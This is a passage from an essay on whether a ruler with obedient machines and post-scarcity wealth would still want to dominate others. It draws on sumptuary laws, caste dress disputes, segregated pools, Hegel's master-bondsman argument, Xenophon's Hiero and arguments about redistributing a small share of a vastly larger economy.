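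These rules took effect in February 1364 and lasted about a year. According to *Edward III* (Parliament Rolls of Medieval England, 2005), the Commons asked in 1365 that everyone be free to decide how they and their households dressed and ate, and the king agreed. But the Commons, mostly country gentlemen and townsmen, did not object to such laws in principle. In 1463 they asked for a new one, which the Ames Foundation's editor calls the first in England to last for any length of time.

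### Watchmen at the gates of London

Elizabeth I's government made the most determined attempt to enforce the English laws, which Hooper (1915) describes in *The Tudor Sumptuary Laws*. From 1562, each ward of London had to appoint four men to look for offenders, and these men could keep half of what offenders forfeited. Tailors had to sign £40 bonds promising to use no more than a yard and three quarters of cloth for the outside of a pair of hose, the puffed breeches then in fashion. A few years later, watchmen stood at the city gates for nine hours a day to inspect the clothes of people entering.

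London treated servants more harshly than gentlemen when enforcing the dress laws. When officers arrested a servant, Richard Walweyn, for his enormous hose, the aldermen held him until he got a lawful pair and hung up the old ones in public as an example of extreme folly. Two gentlemen who dressed similarly only had to promise to dress properly, on pain of a £20 penalty. The city willingly disciplined its apprentices, but repeatedly asked the government to relax the rules for its less wealthy citizens. Outside London and the universities, most magistrates did very little to enforce them.

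England repealed all its dress laws in 1604, but Hooper thinks the elite still cared whether commoners looked like them. The first bill that year would have abolished the existing laws but let James I regulate dress by proclamation. MPs rejected it by 125 votes to 75 on its first reading, according to *House of Commons Journal Volume 1*. The journal also records much dispute before they passed another bill in June, which apparently didn't give the king that power. In Hooper's reconstruction, the Commons still believed in regulating dress and were defending Parliament against the king. Several later bills would have brought the rules back, but none became law.

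### Merchants who outshone their superiors

Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers from the early seventeenth century to 1868, merchants ranked below the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, but many were much richer. An essay in Works in Progress reports that in 1876 only about one samurai in twenty received a stipend worth more than 100 yen, or a little over $4,000 today. Very few samurai had openly given up their rank for better-paid work. They evidently valued rank a great deal, though it also gave them a small but safe income.

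*What were sumptuary edicts?*, from Viewing Japanese Prints, describes the rules for townspeople. In 1649 the government issued its first comprehensive list for Edo, now Tokyo, banning gold lacquer decoration, gold-lacquered saddles and houses trimmed with gold or silver leaf. Other edicts banned gold thread. In 1681, the wife of a merchant called Ishikawa Rokubei dressed so magnificently to watch the shogun pass that he took her for the wife of a great lord. He was furious when he learned who she was, and he confiscated all her husband's property and banished the family from the city.

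In 1842, officials banished the actor Ichikawa Danjūrō VII for extravagance, particularly for wearing real samurai armour on stage. He lived comfortably in Osaka during his ten years of exile.

Such punishments were rare. The government mostly relied on threats, and few arrests are recorded. People joked about "three-day laws" that everyone soon ignored, but the rules did change fashion. According to Samurai Archives' *Sumptuary regulations*, after a crackdown in the 1680s people replaced forbidden materials such as gold thread with subtler designs and finer dyeing. This let them obey the rules and still show off to anyone who knew what to look for.

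The shogunate also cared about merchants' clothes because it worried that luxurious townsmen would undermine the discipline of the samurai, on whom its power depended. The historian Katsuya Hirano, in *The Politics of Dialogic Imagination*, describes officials who thought popular culture harmed morals, social order and the economy. Rokubei's punishment is the best evidence of a positional motive, because the shogun became angry only when he learned the woman's rank. The same dress would have been acceptable on a lord's wife. But the shogun may also have seen disrespect as the first step towards disobedience.

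### Why the laws multiplied and then disappeared

Desierto and Koyama (2024), in *The Political Economy of Status Competition*, explain the European laws with a model in which an elite wants to stay ahead of the class below. The elite's satisfaction depends on its ordinary goods and on

*l*ᴱ − *l*ᴮ,

where *l*ᴱ is the finery the elite buys and *l*ᴮ is the finery commoners buy. This is a gap preference, and the elite can widen the gap by buying more finery or by passing a law that limits what commoners buy. But a law costs money to enforce, and the cost rises as commoners buy more of the forbidden goods. Commoners who break the law risk a fine.

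Suppose commoners can't afford silk, so the elite doesn't need a law to stop them buying it. Then wages rise, and the elite could spend 10 on silk while commoners spend 6, a gap of 4. If the elite instead spends 1 of its 10 on enforcing a law that holds commoners to 2, the gap is 9 − 2, or 7, so the law is worth having. Later everyone is richer, and the elite could spend 20 and commoners 12. Commoners can now afford to risk the fines. If the elite spends 3 on enforcement and commoners buy 12 anyway, the gap falls from 8 to 5, so the elite does better to drop the law and buy more silk. The model therefore predicts that such laws become more common as a country grows richer, and then less common.

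Desierto and Koyama collected 1,181 laws passed across Europe between 1100 and 1850. Countries passed most of them when income per person was middling, and few when they were very poor or relatively rich. This fits the model, but the estimates of medieval income are rough, and comparing each country only with itself at other times makes the pattern less certain.

For a better test of the rise, Desierto and Koyama used more than 300 sumptuary laws from over 40 Italian cities before 1500. After the Black Death, plague kept returning to one city or another, more or less at random, and survivors' wages went up because there were fewer workers. If richer commoners provoke sumptuary laws, cities should have passed more of them after an outbreak, and they did. Each outbreak in the previous two decades multiplied the expected number of laws by about 1.2. The result held when they left out the first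 half-century after the Black Death, so it does not depend on the shock of that first epidemic.

The effect was strong in republics and weak or absent in cities with a single ruler. Desierto and Koyama argue that this is because despots and their circle took a larger share of the city's income, so prosperous craftsmen threatened their standing less. They add that a family as rich as the Medici of Florence could easily outspend everybody. But republics might also have passed laws to stop their leading families from ruining themselves competing with each other. Desierto and Koyama can't separate that motive from a wish to keep craftsmen in their place, because their data show when a city passed a law but usually not what was in it.

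The evidence on why the laws disappeared is thinner, because the Italian data stop in 1500. In France, the number of laws rose and then fell as income grew. Critics there argued that people switched to luxuries the law had not mentioned, and officials had to search workshops increasingly often. By the eighteenth century, an English servant could buy a ready-made gown for eight shillings, perhaps a week's wages or less.

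If Desierto and Koyama are right, European elites gave up sumptuary laws because policing other people's clothes became too expensive and buying better clothes was enough to set themselves apart, rather than because they had become more generous. Neither of these practical reasons would apply to a post-scarcity ruler. Machines could inspect every wardrobe at trivial cost, and the ruler couldn't stand out by buying more silk if silk were free.

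### Trade, morals and public order

Governments rarely admitted that they wanted to keep people in their place for its own sake. A 1420 ordinance from Palermo cited scripture against vanity. Other governments argued that luxury led to crime or left people unable to pay their taxes. Elizabeth's chief minister, Lord Burghley, wanted to reduce imports he thought England could do without, including silk. Hooper believes merchants put up with limits on their own clothes largely because the laws protected English industry. Craft guilds elsewhere may have supported such laws for the same reason, and some governments may have liked the income from fines. In Venice a fine could be eight times the monthly fee of the notary who handled the cases.

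The sociologist Alan Hunt, in *Governance of the Consuming Passions* (1996), also doubts that sumptuary laws were only about rank. He treats them as attempts to govern growing towns, with a mix of economic, moral and social aims. Townspeople met strangers every day and had to judge who they were by their clothes. Nuremberg's rulers complained in 1657 that the classes were "barely to be known apart", a line that Desierto and Koyama quote from Hunt. Officials could want clothing to show who people were without caring whether those people ranked below them.

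Dukes helped to make the laws, so they could have exempted themselves from a ban on Italian silk whatever the ban was for. Their exemption therefore doesn't rule out that the government wanted to reduce imports, even though a duke's silk cost the country as much as a weaver's.

Some details of the 1463 law are harder to explain without rank. One complaint recorded in it was that fine clothes enriched foreign countries, but it also forbade yeomen and everyone below them to pad their doublets, even with wool, which England produced in huge quantities. It banned people below the rank of knight from wearing velvet, and also from wearing imitation silk that looked like velvet. The imitation was not an extravagance, but it made a squire look like a knight. The law also required gowns to be long enough to cover the buttocks, but it exempted lords, which a concern for decency does not easily explain.

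Enforcement sometimes reached very small luxuries. In the German community of Wildberg, which had about 1,300 inhabitants, officials fined 110 people in the year 1713–14. Desierto and Koyama note that most of the fines were for small items or for calico, a cotton cloth. The wish to stay above others was probably quite common among elites, but it was usually mixed with other motives, and few elites gave up much to satisfy it.

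### The upper-cloth dispute in Travancore

In Travancore, a kingdom at the southern tip of India, people disputed who could wear a plain piece of cloth. Custom required women of low castes to bare their upper bodies in front of people of higher caste as a mark of deference. Women of the Nair caste, who ranked well above them, wore a cloth over the breast and shoulder, but even they were expected to uncover before certain superiors.

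In the early nineteenth century, women of the low-ranking Nadar caste who had converted to Christianity began to cover their upper bodies, with the support of missionaries. The government let converts wear a jacket, but many preferred the shoulder cloth that Nair women wore. Higher-caste men attacked them in markets and tore off their clothes, and mobs burned chapels and schools. In 1829 the government again forbade Nadar women to wear the shoulder cloth. After more riots, and under British pressure, the maharaja proclaimed in 1859 that all Nadar women could cover their upper bodies, but not in the style of the higher castes.

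That condition is the best evidence about motive. Once the government had accepted that Nadar women would be covered, it could hardly claim that covering was harmful in itself, yet it still wanted people to be able to tell a Nadar from a Nair at a glance. Nobody earned more because a Nadar woman wore a jacket instead of a shoulder cloth. The historian Manu Pillai argues that the "breast tax" was a head tax on women and had nothing to do with dress. It would suggest a financial motive if women had paid it to cover themselves, as is popularly believed.

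Landowners also had an economic stake in the wider conflict, because Nadars owed them unpaid labour and they feared that converts would stop doing it. A landowner might reasonably have thought that women who no longer showed deference in the market would soon refuse to work for nothing. Many people also believed caste was sacred, and may have felt they were defending a religious order more than their own place in it. Travancore shows how fiercely people will defend a mark of rank with no material value of its own, but it doesn't show that they would do so if they needed nothing from those below them.

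### Swimming pools that nobody could use

White officials in the southern United States went further and closed parks and pools that their own community enjoyed. Montgomery, Alabama, closed its whole park system at the start of 1959, after Black residents sued to desegregate it, and filled in the big public pool at Oak Park. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public pools after courts ruled against segregation there. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed Jackson's closures by five votes to four, partly because Black and white residents had both lost the pools.

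These towns behaved rather like the players in Zizzo and Oswald's experiments who paid to burn other people's money. White families lost cheap swimming in very hot summers and gained no labour or property in return, so extraction can't explain what the towns did.

A wish to stay on top is only one possible explanation. Jackson's officials said that integrated pools would be neither safe nor economical to run. Some white swimmers believed that sharing water with Black people would give them diseases. The historian Jeff Wiltse, in *Contested Waters* (2007), links the segregation of pools to the decision to let men and women swim together, which made many white people fear contact between Black men and white women. Jackson's record supports Wiltse's explanation, because the city desegregated its parks, golf courses and zoo, and closed only the pools. If its leaders had cared only about rank,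 they would probably have objected to integrated golf courses about as much as to integrated pools.

Still, many of the same white families employed Black women to cook for them and look after their children. They accepted close contact with Black servants but refused contact as equals, so it is hard to separate their disgust from their ideas about rank.

Closing the pools also hurt the people who made the decision less than it hurt poorer white residents, because wealthier families could join private clubs or build their own pools. A post-scarcity ruler could likewise close every public pool and keep a private one. The closures are therefore better evidence that people will deprive others when they lose little themselves than that they will make large sacrifices to do it.

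### Oppression that paid

The opposite view is that most historical oppression served extraction or security, and that restrictions on silk and swimming were exceptions. If so, rulers with obedient machines would have little reason to oppress anyone.

King Leopold II of Belgium's rule of the Congo is some of the strongest evidence that elites have oppressed people for profit, not only to stay above them. He held the Congo as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908. His agents forced villagers to collect wild rubber, held women hostage until the men brought enough, and killed people who resisted. Soldiers cut off hands to prove they had not wasted bullets. A great many people, perhaps millions, died from violence, hunger and disease. Leopold never visited the Congo, so he can hardly have enjoyed commanding its people in person, and the system produced a fortune in rubber and ivory. If machines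 could have tapped the vines, his agents would have had no reason to take hostages.

Leopold was also the constitutional king of Belgium, where he had to work with a parliament, and during his reign the country restricted child labour and gave far more men the vote. The contrast with the terror in the Congo under his rule suggests that the limits on his power mattered more than his personality. But we can't tell from the Congo what he would have done with people whose work he didn't need. He might have left them alone, or taken their land and let them starve. His greed may itself have come partly from a desire for standing, since he spent much of the money from the Congo on palaces and monuments and had long wanted Belgium to have a colony as greater powers did.

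Russian serfdom also began as extraction, if Domar's account is right. Before Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, nobles bargained hard over how much land they would lose and what they would be paid for it, as we would expect if they valued serfs mainly for income. Yet some rich nobles kept serf orchestras and theatre companies, along with far more servants than they needed. These serfs cost money to feed and produced little that their owners could sell, so a ruler who was already rich and didn't need income from serfs might still want to keep them.

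Peasants also remained legally inferior after they were freed. Until 1904, their local courts could sentence them to flogging, from which nobles had long been exempt. Freed peasants still owed heavy payments for their land, and officials flogged people who fell behind. The elite may also have wanted to humiliate peasants even after losing the right to their labour, but we can't tell from the long survival of flogging or the nobles' bargaining what nobles would have done if peasants had owed them nothing.

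The Kim family loses little by keeping North Korea closed, so their refusal to open it doesn't show that they would sacrifice much for the pleasure of ruling. The country would almost certainly be much richer if they opened it to trade and let people move and speak freely. The regime has instead punished unauthorised trade and classified families by their supposed loyalty, so that a grandfather's politics can keep someone out of university or the capital. Ordinary people suffer most from this. The Kims already have palaces, yachts and imported cognac, and greater national wealth would add little to their own comfort.

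It does show that a ruler who has nearly everything material may still keep millions of people poor and afraid. Fear explains this far better than greed alone. North Koreans who could travel and read freely would see how much better people live in South Korea, and might overthrow the government. The communist parties of China and Vietnam opened their economies and kept power, but neither then faced a richer rival state of the same nation with as strong a claim to replace it. A Kim who loved dominance could therefore choose much the same policies as one who only wanted to stay alive. We would need to see what a Kim did once nobody could threaten him to know which motive he had.

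Elites caused much more suffering when they held others down for extraction or security than when rank seems to have mattered for its own sake. No dress law killed people on the scale of Leopold's rubber quotas, and ending forced labour would be an enormous improvement even if rulers still cared who wore silk. But a ruler who forces people to collect rubber at least has a reason to stop once he no longer needs it, while one who wants others to stay beneath him has no such stopping point.

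## Can a ruler get recognition from people he dominates?

If a ruler wants people's respect, dominating them may make that respect worthless to him. If so, he has a selfish reason to stop, whatever his machines can do for him. Philosophers have argued about this since at least the fourth century BC, when the Athenian soldier and writer Xenophon imagined a conversation between Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, and the visiting poet Simonides.

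In Xenophon's *Hiero*, Simonides assumes that tyrants accept the dangers of their position for the honour it brings, since everyone obeys them, stands up when they arrive and praises whatever they do. Hiero, himself a tyrant, replies that he gets no honour. He says that services offered by frightened people "are not honours", and that people give presents to a man they hate just when they most fear him. He can't enjoy the absence of criticism either, because he knows what his silent subjects are thinking. He thinks real honour goes to a benefactor for whom people stand up willingly.

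Frightened subjects and loving subjects behave in the same way, so Hiero cannot tell from their behaviour whether they love him. The Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn describes an extreme case in *The Gulag Archipelago*. At a party conference near Moscow, the audience applauded a tribute to Stalin for eleven minutes because nobody dared to stop first. The director of a paper factory finally sat down, and the police arrested him that night. Stalin could have learned very little about his popularity from that applause.

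Hiero may have exaggerated his misery. In *On Tyranny* (1948), a study of the dialogue, the philosopher Leo Strauss suspected that he did so to keep a clever visitor from wanting to take his place.

### Wanting esteem without wanting to be above others

Rousseau, in *On the Origin of the Inequality of Mankind* (1754), tried to explain why people want esteem. He imagined early humans gathering in front of their huts to sing and dance. They began to watch each other and to want to be watched, and the best singers and dancers got the most attention. Vanity, contempt, shame and envy followed. Rousseau called this concern with how one appears to others *amour-propre*, and distinguished it from *amour de soi*, the concern for one's own survival that animals also have.

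Rousseau thought *amour-propre* had become vicious by his own time. He compared rich men who had tasted the pleasure of command to wolves that have tasted human flesh and will eat nothing else. He wrote that the rich and powerful valued what they had only because others lacked it, and "would cease to be happy the moment the people ceased to be wretched". A post-scarcity ruler who felt this way would have to keep people wretched on purpose. But Rousseau's history is mostly conjecture, and his claim about the rich is hard to reconcile with Ellison and Allen, who compared their yachts with each other's rather than with poorer people's boats.

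In *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* (2008), the philosopher Frederick Neuhouser argues that *amour-propre* is a desire for recognition, and rejects the older reading of it as simply the bad kind of self-love. He describes the desire as relative in two ways, because people want a certain standing compared with others and want those others to recognise it. Equal standing is also a standing compared with others. Someone who wants the same vote and the same courtesy as her neighbours is comparing herself with them, but they can all satisfy that desire at once. Nicholas Dent goes further in *Rousseau on Amour-Propre*, arguing that the rank people properly claim is that of a human being, and that claiming it rules out subjecting anyone else.

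Neuhouser thinks people want more than equal respect. They also want others to see them as the best at something, and they want to come first with the person they love. A society can allow for this because it can have many kinds of contest and many couples. But when people can't get recognition in these ways, their *amour-propre* becomes "enflamed", and they may go to almost any length to get recognition by dominating others.

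McLendon (2014) notes that scholars still disagree about whether people can overcome this inflamed form. Elizabeth Anderson's *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society* (2024) defends a fairly hopeful version of Rousseau's view, in which the need for recognition becomes a desire for superiority only under certain social conditions. She adds that people who win superior esteem then build institutions to keep it within their own group and pass it on to their descendants. Even if she is right, a ruler who grew up in a competitive society would probably already want superiority, and abundance might come too late to prevent it.

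### Why the master's victory disappoints him

According to Axel Honneth, Rousseau left later philosophers two ideas, the need to surpass other people in esteem and mutual respect between equals. Fichte and Hegel developed the second, and Hegel's best-known treatment of it is a short passage on a master and a bondsman in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807).

Hegel begins with two people who each want the other to acknowledge them. Each tries to prove that he cares about more than staying alive, so they begin a fight to the death. If one kills the other, nobody is left to acknowledge the winner. If one instead gives up because he values his life too much, he becomes the other's bondsman, and their relationship lasts. The bondsman's work lets the master enjoy things without working for them, but the master still doesn't have the acknowledgement he fought for.

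Hegel does not set out his reasoning in numbered steps, but we can reconstruct it as follows:

1. The master fights because he wants another person to recognise his worth.
2. Recognition counts for him only if it comes from someone he regards as independent and competent to judge.
3. By making the other person his bondsman, he denies that person this standing.
4. The bondsman's recognition therefore does not count for him.
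5. So his victory defeats its own purpose.

Hegel calls the recognition a master gets from the person he dominates "one-sided and unequal". The master wanted an independent person to acknowledge him, but he has made the only person who could do so dependent on him, so the acknowledgment he gets is not the independent judgment he wanted.

Some scholars doubt that Hegel meant to describe relations between people. A post on the Cambridge Blog mentions one reading in which the master and bondsman are two parts of a single mind. But the argument is worth testing whatever Hegel intended, because if it is right, even a ruler who cared only about himself would have a reason to treat people better.

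Its third step is doubtful. Wealthy Romans bought educated Greeks as tutors and secretaries, and some owners presumably trusted a slave's opinion of a poem more than their friends'. A ruler could likewise respect a composer's judgment of music and still keep him under guard. But like Hiero, he couldn't tell whether the composer meant what he said.

Praise from a dominated person can fail to give a ruler recognition because it is insincere, or because he thinks the person's opinion is worth nothing. A ruler with obedient machines might be able to deal with insincerity by having them read everyone's private letters and report what people really thought of him. This would work at least until people realised and began writing what they wanted the machines to report. Spying would not solve the second problem, because learning that praise is sincere would not make him value the opinion of someone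 he despises.

### Would a ruler want his subjects to be free?

The philosopher Alexandre Kojève made Hegel's passage famous with lectures he gave in Paris in the 1930s. In *An Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, he describes the desire for recognition as wanting another person to recognise "my value as his value". In the opening chapter, *In Place of an Introduction*, he writes that the master risked his life for "a recognition without value for him". Only recognition from someone he considers worthy could satisfy the master, and he does not consider his slave worthy, so Kojève calls the master's position an "existential impasse".

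Kojève believed that slaves discovered their own worth by changing the world through their work (Frost 2023, *Global Governance and Justice*). Over many centuries, he thought, this led to the French Revolution, and it would end with a worldwide state in which all citizens recognised each other as equals. If machines did all the work, the subjects of a post-scarcity ruler could not gain recognition this way. They might find a sense of their own worth in art or friendship, but a ruler who didn't need their work would have less reason to notice.

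Kojève also wrote a review of Strauss's book on Xenophon, in which he claimed that the desire for recognition is behind all political struggle, "including the struggle that leads to tyranny". He concluded that a ruler who wants recognition from as many competent people as possible has reason to make more people competent by freeing slaves, emancipating women and educating everybody.

One of Strauss's objections was that Kojève had replaced affection, which Xenophon wrote about, with recognition. Xenophon's Hiero longs for people to love him, and love does not need a competent judge. People enjoy a dog's affection without supposing that it has assessed their character. A ruler who wanted this kind of love could be pleased by cheering crowds whatever he thought of their judgment, so the second step of Hegel's argument would not apply to him. But Hiero would still want the love to be real, which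 would give him a reason not to rely on fear.

Strauss also thought that Kojève's worldwide state could be a tyranny with no foreign country to escape to. He feared that its ruler would use modern technology to find and suppress even modest attempts at independent thought. Kojève expected a ruler to want independent judges, but Strauss thought he would see them as a threat. Hiero's account supports Strauss, since he says that tyrants recognise brave, wise and just men but fear them and quietly get rid of them.

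The political scientist Francis Fukuyama drew on Kojève in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). He called the desire for recognition as an equal *isothymia* and the desire for recognition as superior *megalothymia*. Equal rights can satisfy everyone's isothymia. Democracies handle megalothymia by giving ambitious people other things to win, such as elections, business deals and sports contests. But Fukuyama worried that some people would get bored with peace and comfort and struggle for the sake of struggling.

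*Megalothymia*, the desire to be recognized as superior, does not defeat itself the way the master's desire does in Hegel. A chess champion wants to be recognized as the best player, and she gets that recognition from opponents who know the game well and are free to disagree. Hegel's argument is therefore an objection to domination, not to rank, so a ruler could accept it and still want to come first.

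### Masters honouring other masters

A master may not care what his slaves think of him if his neighbours admire him for owning them. The sociologist Orlando Patterson made this objection to Hegel in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), a comparison of slavery in dozens of societies. He found that masters usually got the recognition they wanted from other free people, and that the slaves' degradation helped raise their owners' honour. Some peoples kept captives mainly for this honour. The Tupinambá of Brazil, for example, got little useful work from their captives, and eventually killed and ate them.

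Other evidence fits Patterson's view. In the Russian novels that Domar discusses, landowners gain standing from the number of serfs they own, whatever the serfs think of them. Xenophon has Hiero compare himself to an athlete who takes no pleasure in beating amateurs but hates losing to a real opponent. Hiero is richer than any of his citizens, but this doesn't console him when other monarchs have more.

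The desire for recognition may not protect ordinary people from a small group that rules together. Its members could honour each other and treat everyone else as a measure of their own status. They would not care whether their subjects felt contempt or gratitude towards them.

The objection is weaker against a single ruler of the whole world, who would have no free equals. He could try to impress future generations or compare himself with Alexander the Great, but neither they nor Alexander could tell him he had succeeded. For living people to honour him sincerely, he would have to let at least some of them become independent.

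### Rulers who want submission

Some people don't want recognition from those they control. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, the emperor Caligula liked to quote a line from a tragedy, "Let them hate me, so long as they fear me." Hiero's complaint doesn't apply to a ruler who feels that way, because he only wants his subjects to fear him, and they already do.

Hiero wants affection from the young man he loves only if it is given willingly, but he says that taking something from an enemy against his will would be an exquisite pleasure. The enemy's unwillingness is part of the attraction. O'Brien, the torturer in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, has the same idea. He argues that a man can be sure others are obeying his will, and not their own, only if they are suffering.

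Caligula and the fictional O'Brien are extreme cases, but milder forms of the desire seem to be fairly common. Many of the students in Pikulina and Tergiman's experiments paid for anonymous control over a stranger's pay, which couldn't win them the stranger's respect. If a ruler also wants control apart from any respect it might bring, the self-defeat argument doesn't apply to that part of his motivation.

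A ruler could also want both obedience and love, as O'Brien does in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He isn't satisfied with his prisoner Winston's obedience, and keeps torturing him until Winston loves the Party's leader.

### Flattery and manufactured admiration

Hiero sees through his flatterers, but other rulers may believe theirs. In AD 67, the emperor Nero raced a ten-horse chariot at Olympia. Suetonius reports that he fell out, got back in and failed to finish, but the judges still gave him the crown. He rewarded them with money and Roman citizenship. Simonides had warned Hiero against racing his own citizens, because people would envy him if he won and laugh at him if he lost, but no one dared to laugh at Nero.

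Suetonius disliked Nero and wrote decades later, so some of this may be invented. But if he is right, Nero was also terrified of the judges before he performed, as if they might really mark him down. He seems to have half believed the contest was real, even though he couldn't lose, and that may have been enough for him to enjoy the prize. Hegel's argument doesn't account for how easily people can fool themselves, and the people who depend on a ruler make it much easier for him to do so.

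A ruler who controlled every school and news channel could even make his subjects' admiration sincere. Children who heard from birth that he was the greatest man alive might believe it and stand up for him gladly. This would answer Hiero's complaint, since they would not be acting out of fear. But a ruler who wanted an independent judgment would not be satisfied, because he would only be hearing his own opinion repeated, as he would from artificial admirers.

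How much this would bother a ruler depends on his character and how often he thought about it. A ruler who had planned the school lessons himself might find it hard to forget that they had produced the admiration. His grandson, who inherited the throne with the lessons already in place, might sincerely believe the family had earned the admiration.

### Unsatisfied rulers can carry on

The argument therefore holds for some rulers. A ruler who wants recognition from people he respects, has no free equals and isn't easily fooled will not get that recognition by dominating everyone, though he may keep dominating them anyway.

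A ruler may not know why his subjects' applause doesn't satisfy him. He could conclude that they are too frightened to mean it, or just as easily that they aren't applauding enough. He might then demand longer applause, bigger statues and harsher punishments for disrespect. These would make the applause even less informative about what his subjects think of him, and he could respond by demanding still more. Neuhouser's account of inflamed *amour-propre* describes people in this position, who badly want recognition but keep seeking it in a way that prevents them from getting it. Experiments also suggest that having power without respect can make people treat others worse.

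A ruler who understands the problem might still keep his power because it protects him and lets him carry out his plans, or because he enjoys giving orders. Similarly, a banker who gets no respect at work may stay for the salary.

Giving up power can be dangerous too. When Simonides asks why no tyrant has ever resigned, Hiero says that he could never repay everyone he has robbed or serve all the prison terms he has imposed. He calls this the worst misery of tyranny. Some tyrants can resign safely, however. The Roman dictator Sulla had thousands of opponents killed, resigned around 79 BC and died at home soon afterwards, but he had settled many loyal veterans across Italy. A post-scarcity ruler might retire safely too if machines went on guarding him, though he would have to trust his successors not to switch them off.

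History gives little evidence that masters often free people because forced respect disappoints them. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and it should have ended much sooner if this disappointment had made owners unhappy enough to free their slaves. As Frost explains, Kojève thought that those in power give up their advantages only when forced to, and nobody could force a post-scarcity ruler to do so.

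### What would a ruler have to give up?

A ruler who accepted the argument and wanted real esteem could start with the advice Xenophon has Simonides give Hiero. Hiero should hand out prizes himself and leave punishment to others. The prizes should reward good farming, honest dealing, useful inventions and the like, and they needn't cost much, since people work very hard for small prizes in public contests. He should also spend his own money on the city instead of his palace, and order his bodyguards to protect everyone. Simonides adds that a friendly greeting from a ruler pleases people more than the same greeting from anyone else. He tells Hiero that if he does all this, he can travel wherever he likes without fear.

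Subjects would be much better off under a ruler who followed this advice, but he still might not know what they thought of him. Simonides tells Hiero to keep his guards, and people who hope for a prize have a reason to flatter the man who awards it. Kojève thought modern tyrants had already adopted some of these ideas, and cited the Soviet Union's competitions between workers. Strauss asked in reply whether the competitions had come with fewer labour camps, and whether Stalin could safely go sightseeing abroad.

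A ruler can't find out what people think of him unless he makes it safe for them to show disapproval. Suppose he writes a symphony and invites the public to hear it. If he can take away the listeners' houses, he learns almost nothing from their applause. If they own their houses and machines outright and he has no way to punish them, some will probably walk out, but he can believe the ones who stay and clap. A ruler who gives people houses as favours still can't trust their thanks, because, as Hiero remarks, nobody believes a tyrant's gift is really theirs until they are beyond his reach.

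A ruler's promise not to punish critics would not be enough either, because everyone would know that he could break it. He would have to put the power to punish them out of his reach, for example by having independent courts control the machines that guard the country. This would mean giving up much of his domination.

A ruler who stopped dominating people could still rank first in their esteem. Elizabeth Anderson distinguishes hierarchies of power from hierarchies of esteem, and notes that some societies accept unequal esteem for achievement while insisting on equal political power. A former dictator who had given everyone a house and the freedom to insult him might well become the most admired person alive. But he might also learn that most people had hated him all along, and a ruler who suspected this could prefer praise he can't trust to sincere disapproval.

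He might also try to get esteem while giving up less power, by freeing only a few people. A hundred critics with safe estates and full freedom of speech could give him honest opinions of his symphony while everyone else remained under his control. This would help the people still under his control only if the critics cared how he treated them, and free people have often honoured each other without caring about slaves. Simonides even suggests that Hiero's guards could win the citizens' gratitude by protecting them from being murdered by their own slaves.

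## Can everyone else gain greatly while rulers keep their rank?

A ruler might make other people's lives much better without giving up any power, because doing so would cost little. If machines made the economy a million times larger, a tiny fraction of it could make everyone rich. The ruler could keep the rest and remain far ahead of everyone else.

### A small share of a vast economy

The blogger Scott Alexander made a version of this argument in January 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He was writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass" unless they got rich before AI took over all work. Alexander thought a few oligarchs were unlikely to end up owning everything, but argued that other people would be fine even if they did. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to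 give away 10% of his wealth, so in Alexander's worst case his readers would each still own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

Alexander put numbers on the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold, 1% of it will be as large as the whole economy today, and if it grows a million-fold, 0.0001% will be. Redistributing that much would keep people as well off as they are now, even if they had no savings and nobody would pay for their work. By his figures, Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

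Those shares only preserve today's standard of living, but a great improvement would not require much more. Making people ten times richer would take 10% of the economy after 100-fold growth, or 0.001% after million-fold growth. Nor would the givers need to be especially generous. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to the rest of the world, their wealth would have to double about 16 times for the gift to reach $500,000 for every person on earth. That would take 16 years if it doubled annually.

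Alexander expects the rich to give enough, because many people who are making fortunes from AI say they are interested in this kind of charity. Their statements are some evidence of what they would do, but little evidence of what a ruler who took power by force would do. He also concedes that some people might mind if a neighbour had "a 20% bigger moon". An ordinary citizen who felt that way would only be annoyed, but a ruler could take subjects' moons away.

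### What else would the ruler do with the money?

How much a ruler would miss a small share depends on what else the ruler wants to do with it. Some wants are satiable, meaning that more resources stop helping after some point. Someone who owns a whole planet lives hardly any better than someone who owns half of one. A ruler with only satiable wants would have nearly the whole economy to spare.

Other wants are scope-sensitive, meaning they grow with the resources available. A ruler who wants to build as many cathedrals as possible can always use another planet. This ruler has nothing against the subjects, but any resources they use can't go into cathedrals. But giving them 0.001% of the economy would mean building only one fewer cathedral in every 100,000, so a slight concern for people would be enough for the ruler to do it. A scope-sensitive ruler could also be very generous, such as one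 who wanted as many people as possible to be happy.

Many economists assume that each doubling of personal wealth is worth as much as the last. The owner of a galaxy would then gain as much from a second galaxy as someone who spends $1,000 a day would gain from spending $2,000. Most people probably think that the value of extra money falls faster, although new inventions can slow the fall, such as the smartphone, which no fortune could buy in 1990. But even if every doubling is equally valuable, losing 0.001% of a galaxy would be trivial to its owner.

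The small-share argument therefore works for almost any ruler who wants things for their own sake and cares a little about other people. Positional preferences are harder to satisfy, because the ruler may object to the subjects' gain itself, however few resources it takes to provide.

### Why rulers have let people prosper

Rulers have also had a selfish reason to let people prosper. The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, worked it out after reading about the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed people heavily in the 1920s but fought off bandits. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so people have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A "stationary bandit" like Feng expects to rob the same people next year, so he takes only part of what they make,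 stops anyone else from robbing or killing them, and pays for whatever raises their output enough to cover the cost through taxes.

A ruler who collects a third of any increase in national income in taxes will keep spending on things like roads as long as an extra dollar raises national income by at least three dollars, because he gets that dollar back. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The ruler still takes as much as he can. Olson thought rulers' personal luxuries cost little compared with their pursuit of military power, international prestige and more territory.

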